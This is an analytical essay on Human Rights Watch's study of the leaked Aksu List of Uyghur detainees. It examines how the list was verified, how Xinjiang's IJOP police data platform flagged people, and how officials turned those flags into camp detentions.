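# Human Rights Watch's analysis of the Aksu List and the detentions flagged by Xinjiang's police data platform

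## Where the Aksu List came from and how it was checked

The Aksu List is a leaked spreadsheet that names more than 2,000 Uyghurs whom officials in Aksu prefecture, in China's north-western region of Xinjiang, sent to "political education" camps between 2016 and 2018. The public knows of it through Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), an analysis released on 9 December that year. Its central claim is that a police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, arbitrarily selects Turkic Muslims (Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mainly Muslim peoples of Xinjiang who speak Turkic languages) for possible detention. It adds that the list "strongly suggests" that most people the system selects are detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. It is more cautious about the platform's link to the people on the list, stating that the system "apparently flagged" them before officials evaluated them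 and sent them to the camps.

Xinjiang covers a sixth of China's territory and has nearly 26 million people, about 45 per cent of them Uyghur and 42 per cent Han Chinese, according to the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022). After riots in the regional capital in 2009 and a series of deadly attacks in other Chinese cities, the government opened a "Strike Hard" campaign in May 2014 against what it called terrorism and religious extremism. The crackdown grew far harsher from late 2016, after the Communist Party appointed Chen Quanguo as the region's party secretary. Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents*, a guide to the files leaked since 2019, dates the great expansion of the camps to after his appointment.

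Officials hold people in these camps for indoctrination without charge or trial. The US State Department's *2020 Report on International Religious Freedom* puts the number of detainees since April 2017 at more than one million. *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention*, from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, puts it at up to 1.8 million. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and says all their "trainees" had graduated by October 2019.

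The platform gathers data about residents from many surveillance systems. It flags people for investigation by sending their names to officials, who decide whether to detain them. The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, which has been on the US export blacklist since October 2019, runs the platform.

Human Rights Watch had described the platform in February 2018 and reverse-engineered the police's mobile app for it in May 2019. That work showed what the system was designed to look for. The Aksu List added a different kind of evidence, the names of people who had been detained. DW's *Uighur detentions 'turbocharged' by technology* (2020) quotes Maya Wang, the organisation's senior China researcher, who called the list the first sight of "the IJOP in action in detaining people" (IJOP is the platform's usual abbreviation). "First" may slightly overstate it, since the Karakax List, a leaked file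 that became public in February 2020, also mentions the platform repeatedly.

### The route of the file

An anonymous person in Xinjiang sent the spreadsheet to Radio Free Asia's Uyghur Service in late 2018. The service gave it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020, and the analysis appeared four months later.

Some press reports merge these steps. Radio Free Asia wrote that its Uyghur Service had provided the list in late 2018, and RFE/RL's *Rights Group Details Role Of Big Data To Target Uyghurs* also says the broadcaster provided it in 2018. DW left out the broadcaster, so the file seems to have gone straight from the source to Human Rights Watch. This looks like hasty summarizing and nothing worse, but the two dates matter for judging the document. An intermediary held the file for about twenty months before anyone at Human Rights Watch examined it, and the case that it is genuine rests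 partly on its having left Xinjiang when the intermediary says it did.

### What the spreadsheet contains

The file is an Excel sheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees". "Trainee" is the official word for a person in a camp, so the title links the data system to detention. The columns include each person's name and gender, the date they entered a camp, a reason for the detention, a facility or cell number, the number of the batch in which the platform flagged them, and the reason it flagged them, usually in no more than a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch had to infer some of this from the sheet itself. For example, it wrote only that column F "appears to be" the reasons officials give for detaining someone. If the title means what it seems to mean, the sheet covers only people the platform had flagged, so it can't be used to estimate how many others in the same area reached the camps by another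 route.

The detention dates run from mid-2016 to late 2018, and the list is about half men and half women. On the busiest day officials detained well over 100 people. An even spread of 2,000 detentions over the whole period would be two or three a day, so at least some of the detentions came in sweeps. The earliest dates are a little odd because they fall many months before April 2017, when both Radio Free Asia and the US State Department say the mass detentions began. Human Rights Watch does not explain these early dates, although an official it interviewed in 2019 also said the arrests began in 2016.

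The list seems to come from one part of the prefecture, where Uyghurs are 80 per cent of the residents. Human Rights Watch is confident that every person on it is Uyghur. If that is right, the list includes nobody from the remaining fifth of the population. A selection made without regard to ethnicity would have included roughly 400 non-Uyghurs.

### Checks on the names and numbers

Most of the checks address whether the people listed are real and whether the authorities compiled the file, but hardly any address whether the recorded reasons for detention are true.

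In the simplest check, Human Rights Watch shared the list with Uyghurs abroad who come from that part of Aksu, and they recognised 18 names as those of immediate family members. That is fewer than one name in a hundred, but the low share does not count against the list, because there must be few people from one district who live abroad, hear of such a request and dare to answer it. The relatives could confirm that these 18 people exist. Human Rights Watch does not report that they also confirmed the dates or reasons in the list, and relatives who have lost contact with home could hardly do so.

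The sheet also holds nearly 200 distinct Chinese identity numbers. China's Supreme People's Court runs a website that names people on a blacklist under the country's social credit system, mostly people who have defied a court judgment, and Human Rights Watch compared the numbers with those on the site. Two matched. An identity number has 18 digits, and a forger who made numbers up would very rarely hit on that of a blacklisted person, so even two matches are good evidence that some of the numbers are real. (A forger who copied real numbers out of another register would pass the same test.)

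Human Rights Watch adds that the rate, about 1 per cent, is consistent with the rate for the Karakax List, whose additional personal details allowed fuller verification. The significance of that agreement is easy to overstate.

With two hits in about 200, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, and many lists of real people would have a rate in that range.

Of the 27 distinct Chinese mobile numbers on the sheet, 14 led to accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging service. In most cases the photos, names and locations suggested that the account holders were Uyghurs from Aksu. Guessed numbers would not produce that result, but the accounts don't show whether their holders, or anyone close to them, were ever in a camp. Little can be concluded from the 13 numbers without a result, since people change their numbers and can hide their accounts from searches. The sheet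 also has two foreign numbers. One still worked, and the woman who answered was the sister of a detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. The sister's account of a police interrogation fits the date and stated reason in the entry. This was the only check that tested the details of an entry as well as the person's identity.

Some entries record that a person went to a camp after finishing a prison sentence, and 20 of them name the crime. Human Rights Watch searched for those 20 full names in the Supreme People's Court's database of verdicts and found none. It reported this and noted that the database is far from comprehensive. How much the result matters depends on how many such verdicts the courts put online. If they published one in ten, a search for 20 real convicts would still find nothing about 12 per cent of the time. If they published one in fifty, that would rise to about 67 per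 cent. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the list, but it leaves the criminal records in those entries without outside confirmation.

### Checks on the file and its sender

The file's metadata suggest that it was last modified in late 2018, which matches when Radio Free Asia's source supplied it. Metadata are easy to alter, so this is weak evidence on its own. Together with the broadcaster's account, though, the metadata make it less likely that anyone edited the sheet during the twenty months before Human Rights Watch received it. They also place the sheet before the large leaks of internal Xinjiang documents, which began in November 2019, according to Amnesty International. A forger working in late 2018 would have known the platform's name from published research but would have had none of those leaked records to copy.

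Human Rights Watch found the terms in the Aksu List consistent with those in other official documents from Xinjiang. It also showed the full list to two experts on the repression there, whom it does not name. Both judged that the list appears authentic, based on details such as the length of detentions and the wording. This kind of judgment rests on resemblance, so it can expose a clumsy fake and supports the view that someone inside the bureaucracy wrote the list. It can't establish whether the recorded reasons for detention are true, because an official can use the right terms and still enter a convenient reason.

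The best evidence about the sender comes from audiovisual recordings that the same person sent Radio Free Asia between mid and late 2018. Human Rights Watch concluded that the recordings came from inside a detention facility in Aksu. Their embedded coordinates point to a large building complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had already identified as a political education camp.

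Chinese officials dispute the institute's map, claiming that most of its 380 suspected sites were schools, government agencies, hospitals, houses and shops, the state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported. According to the US broadcaster VOA, the institute drew on satellite images, construction tenders, earlier reports and witness accounts. In a later update it added 11 sites and removed six, because four were duplicates and two no longer seemed to be detention centres. Those are few corrections for a list of that size, though the institute was checking its own work.

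If the location is right, the recordings show that the source had access to a camp, or to someone with such access. Such a person could plausibly have obtained the camp's files, but the recordings do not show that the spreadsheet came from the same building. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Human Rights Watch withholds the details of its analysis to protect the source.

### An unpublished list

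Human Rights Watch has not published the list. It also obscured the exact location, the exact dates and some of the figures, so its account often uses expressions like "over 2,000" and "well over 100". A precise place and date would endanger the source by helping the authorities find who leaked the spreadsheet, since only a limited number of people can have had access to one area's data. Without the list, other researchers cannot count the entries or test how Human Rights Watch sorted the reasons.

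The news agency AFP saw parts of the list. Its report, published in The Jakarta Post as *Big data 'turbocharged' repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020), noted that officials' stated reason for detaining many people was simply that the platform had "flagged" them. In those rows, a reader can learn what the person had done only if the platform's own column records it.

Amnesty International treats the Aksu List as a government record without qualification. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published a set of classified documents on the camps, the China Cables, in 2019, is more cautious. Its *Uighur repression 'turbocharged by technology,' confidential documents show* describes the list as "believed to be leaked from Xinjiang". OHCHR names five sets of leaked files that it considered for its assessment, and the Aksu List is not among them. This doesn't mean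 the UN office rejected the list, because it was naming files that had become public at least in part or that it had received directly. The list was unpublished, so it would have qualified only if someone had given it to the office.

### The Chinese government's response

Neither the Aksu government nor the regional authorities immediately answered AFP's requests for comment, according to The Jakarta Post. At the foreign ministry's daily briefing on 9 December, an AFP reporter asked about a big data programme that flags people for detention, but did not mention a leaked list. In the English text of the bilingual transcript, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on 9 December, 2020* (2021), Zhao calls Human Rights Watch "full of bias" and sees "no point in wasting my breath on refuting its nonsense". The Chinese text is shorter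 and milder, and ends by calling the organisation's remarks not worth a rebuttal. In neither version does Zhao address the list or deny that such a programme exists.

Twelve days later, officials from Xinjiang held a long press conference at the ministry. The Liberian newspaper The New Dawn printed the transcript as *21st Press Conference by Xinjiang Uygur Autonomous Region on Xinjiang-related issues*. The officials brought a man from Aksu prefecture who now ran a car repair shop and who praised the training centre there. They denied that "re-education camps" had ever existed, attacked the Australian institute at length and accused the researcher Adrian Zenz of fabricating the Karakax List. They did not mention the Aksu List or Human Rights Watch. By October 2021, CGTN reported, the officials were instead blaming the Karakax List on members of the East Turkistan movement.

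The authorities have responded in more detail where names were public. KVIA's *Chinese government disputes Xinjiang detention records leaked to CNN* reports that the governor of Karakax County disputed that county's list after what he called a careful investigation. Radio Free Asia's *China Smears Former Xinjiang Residents Who Testified About Abuses in the Region* reports that officials also said they had checked more than 12,000 people in public databases of victims and found nearly 1,350 of them "fabricated". The authorities had no public names from the Aksu List to check, and they do not seem to have issued a comparable rebuttal.

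## How the police platform flagged people

A row in the Aksu List gives the outcome of a flag in a sentence or two. The evidence for what came before that outcome comes mainly from two earlier Human Rights Watch investigations. The first, published in February 2018, used official reports, interviews and procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016 to show what kinds of data went into the platform. The second, published in May 2019, reverse-engineered the mobile app through which officials received the platform's alerts and showed what many of those alerts were about. Neither investigation had access to the central system, where the platform picked out names.

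### The data

Much of the data came from equipment that people passed in daily life. According to notices Human Rights Watch found, the platform received footage from cameras in places such as supermarkets, schools and the homes of religious figures, and some of the cameras had facial recognition or night vision. "Wifi sniffers" collected the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and checkpoints sent in number plates and ID card numbers. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch's report on the app, adds that some checkpoints have "data doors", which read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. The platform could use this data to chart the movements of phones, ID cards and vehicles across the region.

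The platform also drew on electricity use, petrol station visits and parcel deliveries. The parcel records included x-ray images of packages and photographs taken before and after they were opened. Older government files supplied health, family planning, banking and legal records.

Officials entered the rest of the data by hand. Teams visited homes, sometimes every day if they distrusted the family, and submitted what they learned. In 2017 a businessman in Ürümqi, the regional capital, had to fill in a form for the platform that asked how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he attended and whether he had been to any of 26 "sensitive" countries. It also asked whether he was Uyghur, whether the authorities considered him trustworthy and whether the platform had already flagged him. An earlier flag, or a visiting official's dislike of someone, could therefore be entered into the platform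 as new data.

Police also searched phones. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), based on a leaked police database from Ürümqi, describes handheld devices called "anti-terrorism swords" that copy a phone's contacts and messages, which then go into the platform. In one week of 2018, officers in a neighbourhood of about 30,000 residents used them on 2,057 people.

### What the app contained

In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app dating from November 2017, well within the period of the detentions on the Aksu List. The organisation had no police login, so it enlisted Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, which decompiled the code and rebuilt the app so that its screens would open without a login. Some screens appeared in full, but others crashed or stayed blank because they had no data from the server, and the investigators had to work out from the code what those screens were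 for.

Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018) grades each of its 24 findings by certainty. It counts four as proven human rights violations, although its headings mark only three as proven and the fourth as "evident". The three are the recording of blood type and political views, alerts about electricity use, and reports on tools that could be used to make explosives. Most of the others are labelled "assumed", which means that the firm saw signs of a violation but did not know the wider context. Human Rights Watch's full report keeps much of this caution, often writing that a screen "suggests" something, but its press release presents the same functions as fact.

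When officials record someone's details on the street or in a camp, the app gives them a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention. Some types concern religion, such as unofficial imams and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others include people who have stopped using a smartphone, who seldom use their front door, or who have already been through political education. The last type is "other". Officials choose the type themselves, though the platform also issues its own alerts for a few types, such as abnormal electricity use.

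Another form records which of 51 internet tools a person uses. Most are foreign messaging services, such as WhatsApp and Telegram, or virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship. The list also includes iMessage, which comes with every iPhone.

Officials receive the platform's alerts as "investigative missions". Most are requests for an inquiry and a report. When the system recognises someone at a checkpoint, the alert can include an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Cure53 thought that headquarters set these instructions but that officers might be able to edit them.

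### Simple rules and a black box

From the missions, Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system seemed to run on conditional statements of the form "if a, then b". Two of them, in plain words, are:

- If the person buying petrol for a car is not its registered owner, then alert an official to investigate.
- If the system loses track of someone's phone, then alert an official to find out why.

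The petrol rule depends on a scheme that began in July 2016, under which petrol stations read a car's number plate and make the driver swipe an ID card. The platform can then compare the driver with the registered owner. If they differ, an official has to find out why and choose a reason from a menu, such as that the car was borrowed, rented or recently sold. The official also notes whether the case looks suspicious and needs further investigation. The check only compares two databases and doesn't require a theory of who becomes a terrorist, so a son who fills up his father's car would trigger it.

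The electricity alerts are harder to interpret because the app doesn't define "unusual" consumption. They give its dates and the meter reading. The threshold could be a fixed number, or the central system could estimate it from a household's past use. In October 2016, a police researcher described something like the second method when discussing an unnamed data platform in Kashgar prefecture. The researcher said that if a person who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would visit to check how it was being used. Researchers from the Xinjiang police and CETC, the state military contractor that Human Rights Watch names as the platform's builder, published work on using electricity consumption to predict how threatening people were. It is unknown whether the platform ever used such a method.

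Human Rights Watch calls the central system "largely a black box" and says it is unclear how far it used big data algorithms. The anthropologist Darren Byler, who examined the Ürümqi files for The Intercept, saw signs that machine learning was becoming more important. His main evidence was face recognition, which officers in one precinct used on 935 people in a week. Face recognition uses machine learning, but it identifies people rather than predicting what they will do.

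Some of the platform's output looks like the work of a human analyst. In one case it sent Ürümqi police an order to investigate a WeChat group called "Travelers", on the grounds that it had over 200 members from ethnic minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners. The flags may therefore have come from a mixture of fixed rules, human judgment and perhaps statistical prediction, but nobody outside the system can determine the proportions. Even the petrol rule counts as predictive policing in the broad sense, since it uses data to pick people out before anyone has established that a crime took place.

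### Ms. T's phone calls

The best-documented flag on the Aksu List is that of Ms. T, whose sister Human Rights Watch reached by phone. Ms. T's entry lists "links to sensitive countries" as the reason for the flag and records four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017, including their length to the second.

The number belonged to Ms. T's sister, who said the police who interrogated Ms. T asked specifically about her because she lives abroad. The sister has had no direct contact with the family since, but she heard through an intermediary that Ms. T, presumably after her release from a camp, was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends. She believes the work is forced, because Ms. T had been training for a different career.

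Human Rights Watch infers that the system is programmed to pick out foreign calls. The call lengths support part of this, since they almost certainly come from phone records; a neighbour or visiting official would be unlikely to know them. But they don't show whether a rule searched everyone's calls for foreign numbers or someone looked up Ms. T's calls after something else had drawn attention to her.

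The app has a category for people "linked to those abroad", but Cure53 searched the code for the 26 sensitive countries and found no list of them. The firm acknowledged that the countries might be present as internal codes. If there was a rule about sensitive countries, it may well have been in the central system, which the investigators could not examine.

A case from Ürümqi makes such a rule somewhat more likely. Community workers there noted that a driver was in re-education in his home county after "strange" night-time calls and communication with "key countries". The note comes from a different leak and a different part of Xinjiang, so Ms. T's flag was at least not peculiar to one office in Aksu. However, the driver may have made calls himself, while Ms. T only answered them, according to her entry.

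### Batches, levels and dates

The batch numbers on the Aksu List suggest that the platform issued names in numbered groups as well as in single alerts like those in the app. This fits the accounts of two people who told Human Rights Watch before its 2018 report that they had seen the platform's computer interface generate lists of people for the police to round up. Human Rights Watch does not say how many batches there were, how large they were or what the people in one batch had in common. The published analysis also doesn't compare batch numbers with detention dates, which could show whether the days with well over 100 detentions followed the arrival of a new batch.

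The list also shows flags at two levels of government, the region and the prefecture below it. At both levels, most flags concerned a person's relationships or communications. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether or how the analysis differed between the two levels. The prefecture may have run its own searches, or the label may only show which office passed the name on.

The earliest detentions, in mid-2016, are hard to reconcile with what is known about when the platform started. CETC announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for a big data programme to predict terrorism. The procurement notices for the platform begin in August 2016, and an official report from Karakax County about training on the app dates from February 2017. Kashgar, not Aksu, appears to have been among the first areas with a complete system in regular use.

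A trial version of the platform may have been running in Aksu by mid-2016. One of the 36 person types covers people who had gone "off-grid" since 1 January 2016, so the authorities were interested in movements from that date, though they could have collected the records later. Officials may also have run the names of existing detainees through the platform and filled in the columns afterwards. If so, the detentions came before the flags, and the earliest rows would not show the platform selecting anyone. This doubt doesn't apply to Ms. T's entry, because her calls date from March 2017, when the platform was already in use in parts of Xinjiang.

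### The makers and the faults in the software

According to the procurement notices, a company wholly owned by CETC supplied the platform. The app's copyright notice and digital certificate show that another firm, HBFEC, developed it. CETC owned all of HBFEC until 2017 and nearly 40 per cent afterwards. Neither company answered Human Rights Watch's letter.

In September 2025 the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) that software from a different company, Shanghai-based Landasoft, "powered" the platform, and that Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015. The evidence includes a leaked copy of the software, over 20,000 company emails and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. Reporters checked the leaked material by searching phone numbers and comparing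 it with public information, according to *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police* (Kang, 2025).

The software compiled a file on each person from a central police database and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people and computed risk scores. Many scores started from 100 points, with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. This required only simple subtraction, so the scores are not evidence of sophisticated prediction. They do complicate Human Rights Watch's earlier finding that most of the behaviours in the app were neutral as to ethnicity and religion, because deducting points for being Uyghur would bias the outcome even if the alerts were neutral. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it does not target any ethnicity.

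Landasoft's emails also show engineers rushing to fix a bug to "release" hundreds of people whom the system had categorised as high-risk. Kang does not say whether these people were in custody or only in the wrong category, or where they lived, so the bug can't explain any particular entry on the Aksu List. A former police officer who checked people's ID cards found that cameras had often misidentified them.

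Landasoft had earlier sold i2, IBM's police analysis software, and one of its project managers wrote in an email that "the platform is developed based on i2". A companion article, the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, goes further and states that Landasoft copied i2. IBM replied that it had ended relations with Landasoft in 2014, had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. This reply does not settle whether Landasoft copied i2.

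How Landasoft's work related to CETC's is unclear. The Intercept linked the Ürümqi database to a Landasoft product called iTap, and described the platform as a separate government system that sent "pushes" to the police. The Xinjiang Documentation Project, which received internal reports from that leak, says Landasoft developed a "Report App" for passing on tips about suspicious people. The journalist Yael Grauer obtained the Landasoft material behind both The Intercept's and the Associated Press's reports, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

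One witness, Kalbinur Sidik, saw a Landasoft program in a district office in Ürümqi in May 2017. An official clicked a button marked "Push Alert", and names filled the screen. The program may have selected those names itself or displayed names that another system had selected. CETC could have held the main contract while Landasoft supplied the analysis software, but none of these accounts documents such an arrangement. It is still unknown which company wrote the part of the system that selected the people on the Aksu List.

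## How officials turned flags into detentions

After receiving a flag, local officials visited or questioned the person. They weighed what they learned with other information about the person's "general performance", then dropped the matter, put the person under watch or sent them to a camp. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020), a study based on that leaked list and thousands of other local government files, gives the closest view of this step.

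Village-based work teams did much of the work. In 2014 Xinjiang's government began a campaign to send 200,000 officials into rural minority areas, and relaunched it in early 2017, weeks before the mass detentions began. Instructions from Hotan prefecture made each official responsible for 40 households. The teams met every evening to discuss what they had found on home visits. Information from those visits also went into the platform, so the teams were sometimes checking suspicions they had raised themselves.

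The teams sorted people into categories. "Untrustworthy" people mostly went to camps, while "focus persons" were more likely to go to detention centres and then to prison. In Uqturpan County, in Aksu prefecture, one team reported in June 2017 that 54 untrustworthy people had gone to a "legal system school" as a result of its evaluation meetings. The passage Zenz quotes mentions the meetings but not the platform.

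### One week in June 2017

The only public figures on what happened to flagged people cover one week and come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), one of the China Cables. From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and criminally detained 706. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508.

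| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Share sent to camps | Criminally detained | Not yet detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% | 0 | 4,156 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% | 542 | 237 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% | 85 | 825 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% | 79 | 290 |
| Total as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64% | 706 | 5,508 |

The four outcomes add up to 23,993, which leaves 419 people unaccounted for, and the prefectures' flags add up to 200 more than the stated total. The English translation assigns the 825 people in the last column to Kashgar, but they must belong to Kizilsu, because Kashgar's other figures already account for everyone flagged there. These discrepancies don't change the main finding that about two in three flagged people were in custody by the end of the week. The bulletin is dated 25 June, so officials had at most seven days to handle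 any of these cases.

The command was dissatisfied with the rest. Some had moved away or died, or someone else was using their identity documents. Others were public employees and students, who were "difficult to handle". The command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to keep looking for them. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, added a handwritten note asking for more intensive checks. A public employee whose check turned up nothing could settle the matter by writing a guarantee, but the bulletin gives farmers and traders no such option.

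Two in three is probably too high a rate for the campaign as a whole. Forty-four per cent of the dated detentions in the Karakax List began between April and June 2017, and Zenz concludes that the week covered by the bulletin fell in a peak period for detentions.

The Aksu List cannot show what share of flagged people were detained, because it includes only people who were detained. In the week the bulletin covers, about 1,000 of the 2,380 people flagged in Aksu prefecture were neither sent to a camp nor criminally detained, and a list like this one would omit all of them. Human Rights Watch's claim that the "vast majority" of flagged people are detained for lawful behaviour can therefore apply only to flagged people who ended up in a camp.

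### Quotas, leading questions and "computers cannot lie"

In mid-2019, Human Rights Watch interviewed an official in the region who helped carry out the platform's work. The official said arrests ran from 2016 to mid-2018 and at first targeted people who spread terrorism videos, funded a banned group or took part in riots. Then every locality got a quota, and "we began to arrest people randomly". The official said those arrested included drunkards, lazy people, and people who quarrelled with neighbours or fought in the street, and that officers accused them of being extremists.

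The official also described how the checks changed. When the platform was new, a mark of "suspicious" from the evaluating officials was enough for the village committee and police to take someone into custody. Later, officials rarely gave that mark. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would visit him and ask whether he had been working in the fields and had gone nowhere else. If he said yes, they entered that answer in the app and closed the case. The official attributed this to conscience or tiredness, and said there were too many checks to do seriously.

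Kang's 2025 investigation for the Associated Press describes far more deference to the software. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, said officers were told that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct". They often obeyed out of fear. Abliz thought the software's perfection was a myth spread by the companies that sold it.

In February 2018 the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss told her it must be a mistake, then looked her up, found her name and said she would end up in the camps. An officer made her sign a confession without telling her what she had done wrong. In another case, a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps was himself flagged, and a civil servant who disliked what was happening went along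 with the arrest.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The official's leading questions concerned routine checks, such as a missing phone signal, while Abliz described lists of targets. An officer could readily clear people in routine checks and still be afraid to question a list. The dates may also matter, since the official places the easier checks in a later period and Qabylqai's flag came while arrests were still under way. Both accounts also play down the responsibility of the people who made the arrests, who could blame either a quota or a computer.

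### Did the platform or the officials drive the detentions?

On one reading, the platform drove the detentions, and officials simply detained the people it selected. On the other, leaders and local officials had already decided to detain people in large numbers and used the platform as one way to find names.

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation. Pei says technology has blind spots, so local officials and informants still have to find people and confirm where they are. Pei estimates from local yearbooks that the most common type of informant makes up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of China's population. Pei also says outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works, because most coverage relies on records of equipment purchases.

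Pei's argument is about China as a whole, where the two main blacklists cover slightly under 1 per cent of the population. Pei says the system works fairly well when few people are under watch. Xinjiang's campaign was much larger in scale, so a data platform that could produce 24,412 names in a week might matter much more there than in an ordinary Chinese county.

Even so, people seem to have decided how large the campaign would be. Six former officers and administrators told Kang about arrest quotas, consistent with the official's 2019 account. One of them, Kalbinur Sidik, saw attendance at her housing compound's compulsory flag-raising ceremony fall from 400 to just over 100. According to ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022), a leaked speech from June 2018 points to Xi's informed and active support for the campaign and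 for further spending on detention facilities. Newsweek, citing a study of police files by Zenz, reported that local officials also had incentives to detain as many people as possible.

The bulletin's figures also suggest that officials did not simply obey. Hotan sent 75 per cent of its flagged people to camps, while Kizilsu sent 28 per cent. Part of the gap could reflect who was flagged and how many of them officials could find. But Hotan criminally detained 542 people that week, while Kashgar, with five times as many flags, criminally detained none. Kashgar's 16,354 flagged people probably included at least one whom Hotan's police would have treated as a criminal suspect. The prefectures were probably applying different standards to the same kind of notice.

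The Karakax List records a notice from the platform as a reason for some detentions. Zenz sorted the reasons into eight categories, and platform notices ranked sixth, behind breaches of birth limits, "untrustworthiness", religion, links abroad and earlier detention. This ranking may understate the platform's role, since officials could have recorded the behaviour without mentioning the flag that brought it to their attention.

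The platform may have changed who was detained, even if it didn't determine how many. About half the people on the Aksu List are women, whereas men make up 90 per cent of the camp detainees in the Karakax List and most of those in Zenz's earlier samples. Zenz has noted that many detainees were heads of households or had influence in their communities. If the Aksu List covers only people whom the platform flagged, as its title suggests, a search through phone calls and family ties may have picked up women whom officials would have passed over. This is a guess based on one unpublished list, and the main group in the Karakax List all came from camps in the county seat, which may have held more men.

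On balance, the evidence suggests that officials' decisions, more than the platform's flags, determined the size of the campaign, though flags may have decided individual cases. Officials had quotas to fill and could close checks when they wanted to. But in 2017 and early 2018 it was dangerous to ignore a name on the platform's list, and being listed seems to have been enough to get someone like Qabylqai detained.

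### Detention without prosecutors or courts

Article 37 of China's constitution requires a prosecutor's office or a court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found that neither appeared to be involved in these detentions. Police and other administrative officials decided whom to detain, and detainees had no access to lawyers or relatives and no trial at which to contest the allegations.

This finding comes from Human Rights Watch's wider research, because none of the columns it describes in the Aksu List would record a prosecutor's approval. The 2017 bulletin supports the finding indirectly. In it, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command mentions prosecutors and courts only when it tells police to preserve evidence of crimes for them. That week, officials sent 22 people to a camp for each person they criminally detained. Article 37 also forbids unlawful deprivation of liberty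 by means other than arrest. People in the camps could not leave, so this ban is relevant even if the government replies that a "trainee" is not under arrest.

Officials sent one man on the Aksu List to a camp merely because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated" and they would have to question him further. In a criminal case, that would be a reason to keep investigating, but here it was the ground for detention, and the man had no obvious way to dispel the suspicion. Human Rights Watch compares the camps to preventive detention, in which officials hold people until they are sure of their loyalty or have instilled it.

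Three entries in the Aksu List suggest that the camps had areas of "common", "strict" and "strong" management, and that people who disobeyed or talked back were sent to the stricter ones. The Karakax List and a camp manual in the China Cables use the same three Chinese names. Under the manual, only people in the mildest area could "graduate", so talking back could mean a longer stay. The matching names are also some evidence that the Aksu List is genuine, because the manual was not yet public in late 2018.

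Officials let some people go home when they were ill, and let one woman go home while she was breastfeeding, but sent them back to detention once they were well. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that officials used these breaks to reconsider whether the people should be detained.

### The platform and release

The Karakax List covers the later decision whether to release someone. It records verdicts on 311 people from Karakax County in Hotan prefecture, all of whom had been in camps. Zenz reports that all 311 had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned, but that officials had detained most of them for other reasons. Human Rights Watch describes them less precisely, as people detained for having relatives abroad.

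The camp manual required several levels of approval for a release, along with a check on the platform for new problems involving the detainee or the family. Someone detained after a flag could therefore be held longer because the platform had since flagged a brother or a daughter. Many release verdicts in the list include the phrase "no other issues", which is consistent with such a check but does not prove that anyone ran it in each case.

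Officials approved about 74 per cent of the 311 people for release and told another 13 per cent to finish the one-year minimum first. The rest had to stay or faced harsher detention. In about 60 per cent of cases, officials mentioned the family's behaviour in the verdict. They first approved one detainee for release because the person's thinking had been "greatly transformed". In a second verdict, they downgraded the change to "average", noted that relatives had not attended flag-raising ceremonies on time, and ordered more study. Officials who watched the family made judgments like these, and the platform at most added to what they knew.

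Supervision continued after release. In some verdicts, officials sent people to work in industrial parks, and one person had to return to a camp after getting into fights and failing to cooperate with community inspections.

### Other uses, inside and outside Xinjiang

By 2018 and 2019 officials were also using the platform's data for decisions unrelated to the camps. Human Rights Watch found government reports of officials using the data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model Communist Party members. Bad data could thus cause someone to lose a job or welfare payments without ever being detained. In Turpan, officials used the platform, along with data from a compulsory health check, to pick politically reliable people for "labour transfers", which send groups of Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China under close and often coercive supervision. Used-car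 halls across Xinjiang had ID readers and cameras to check buyers and sellers, and the platform was connected to databases of second-hand cars.

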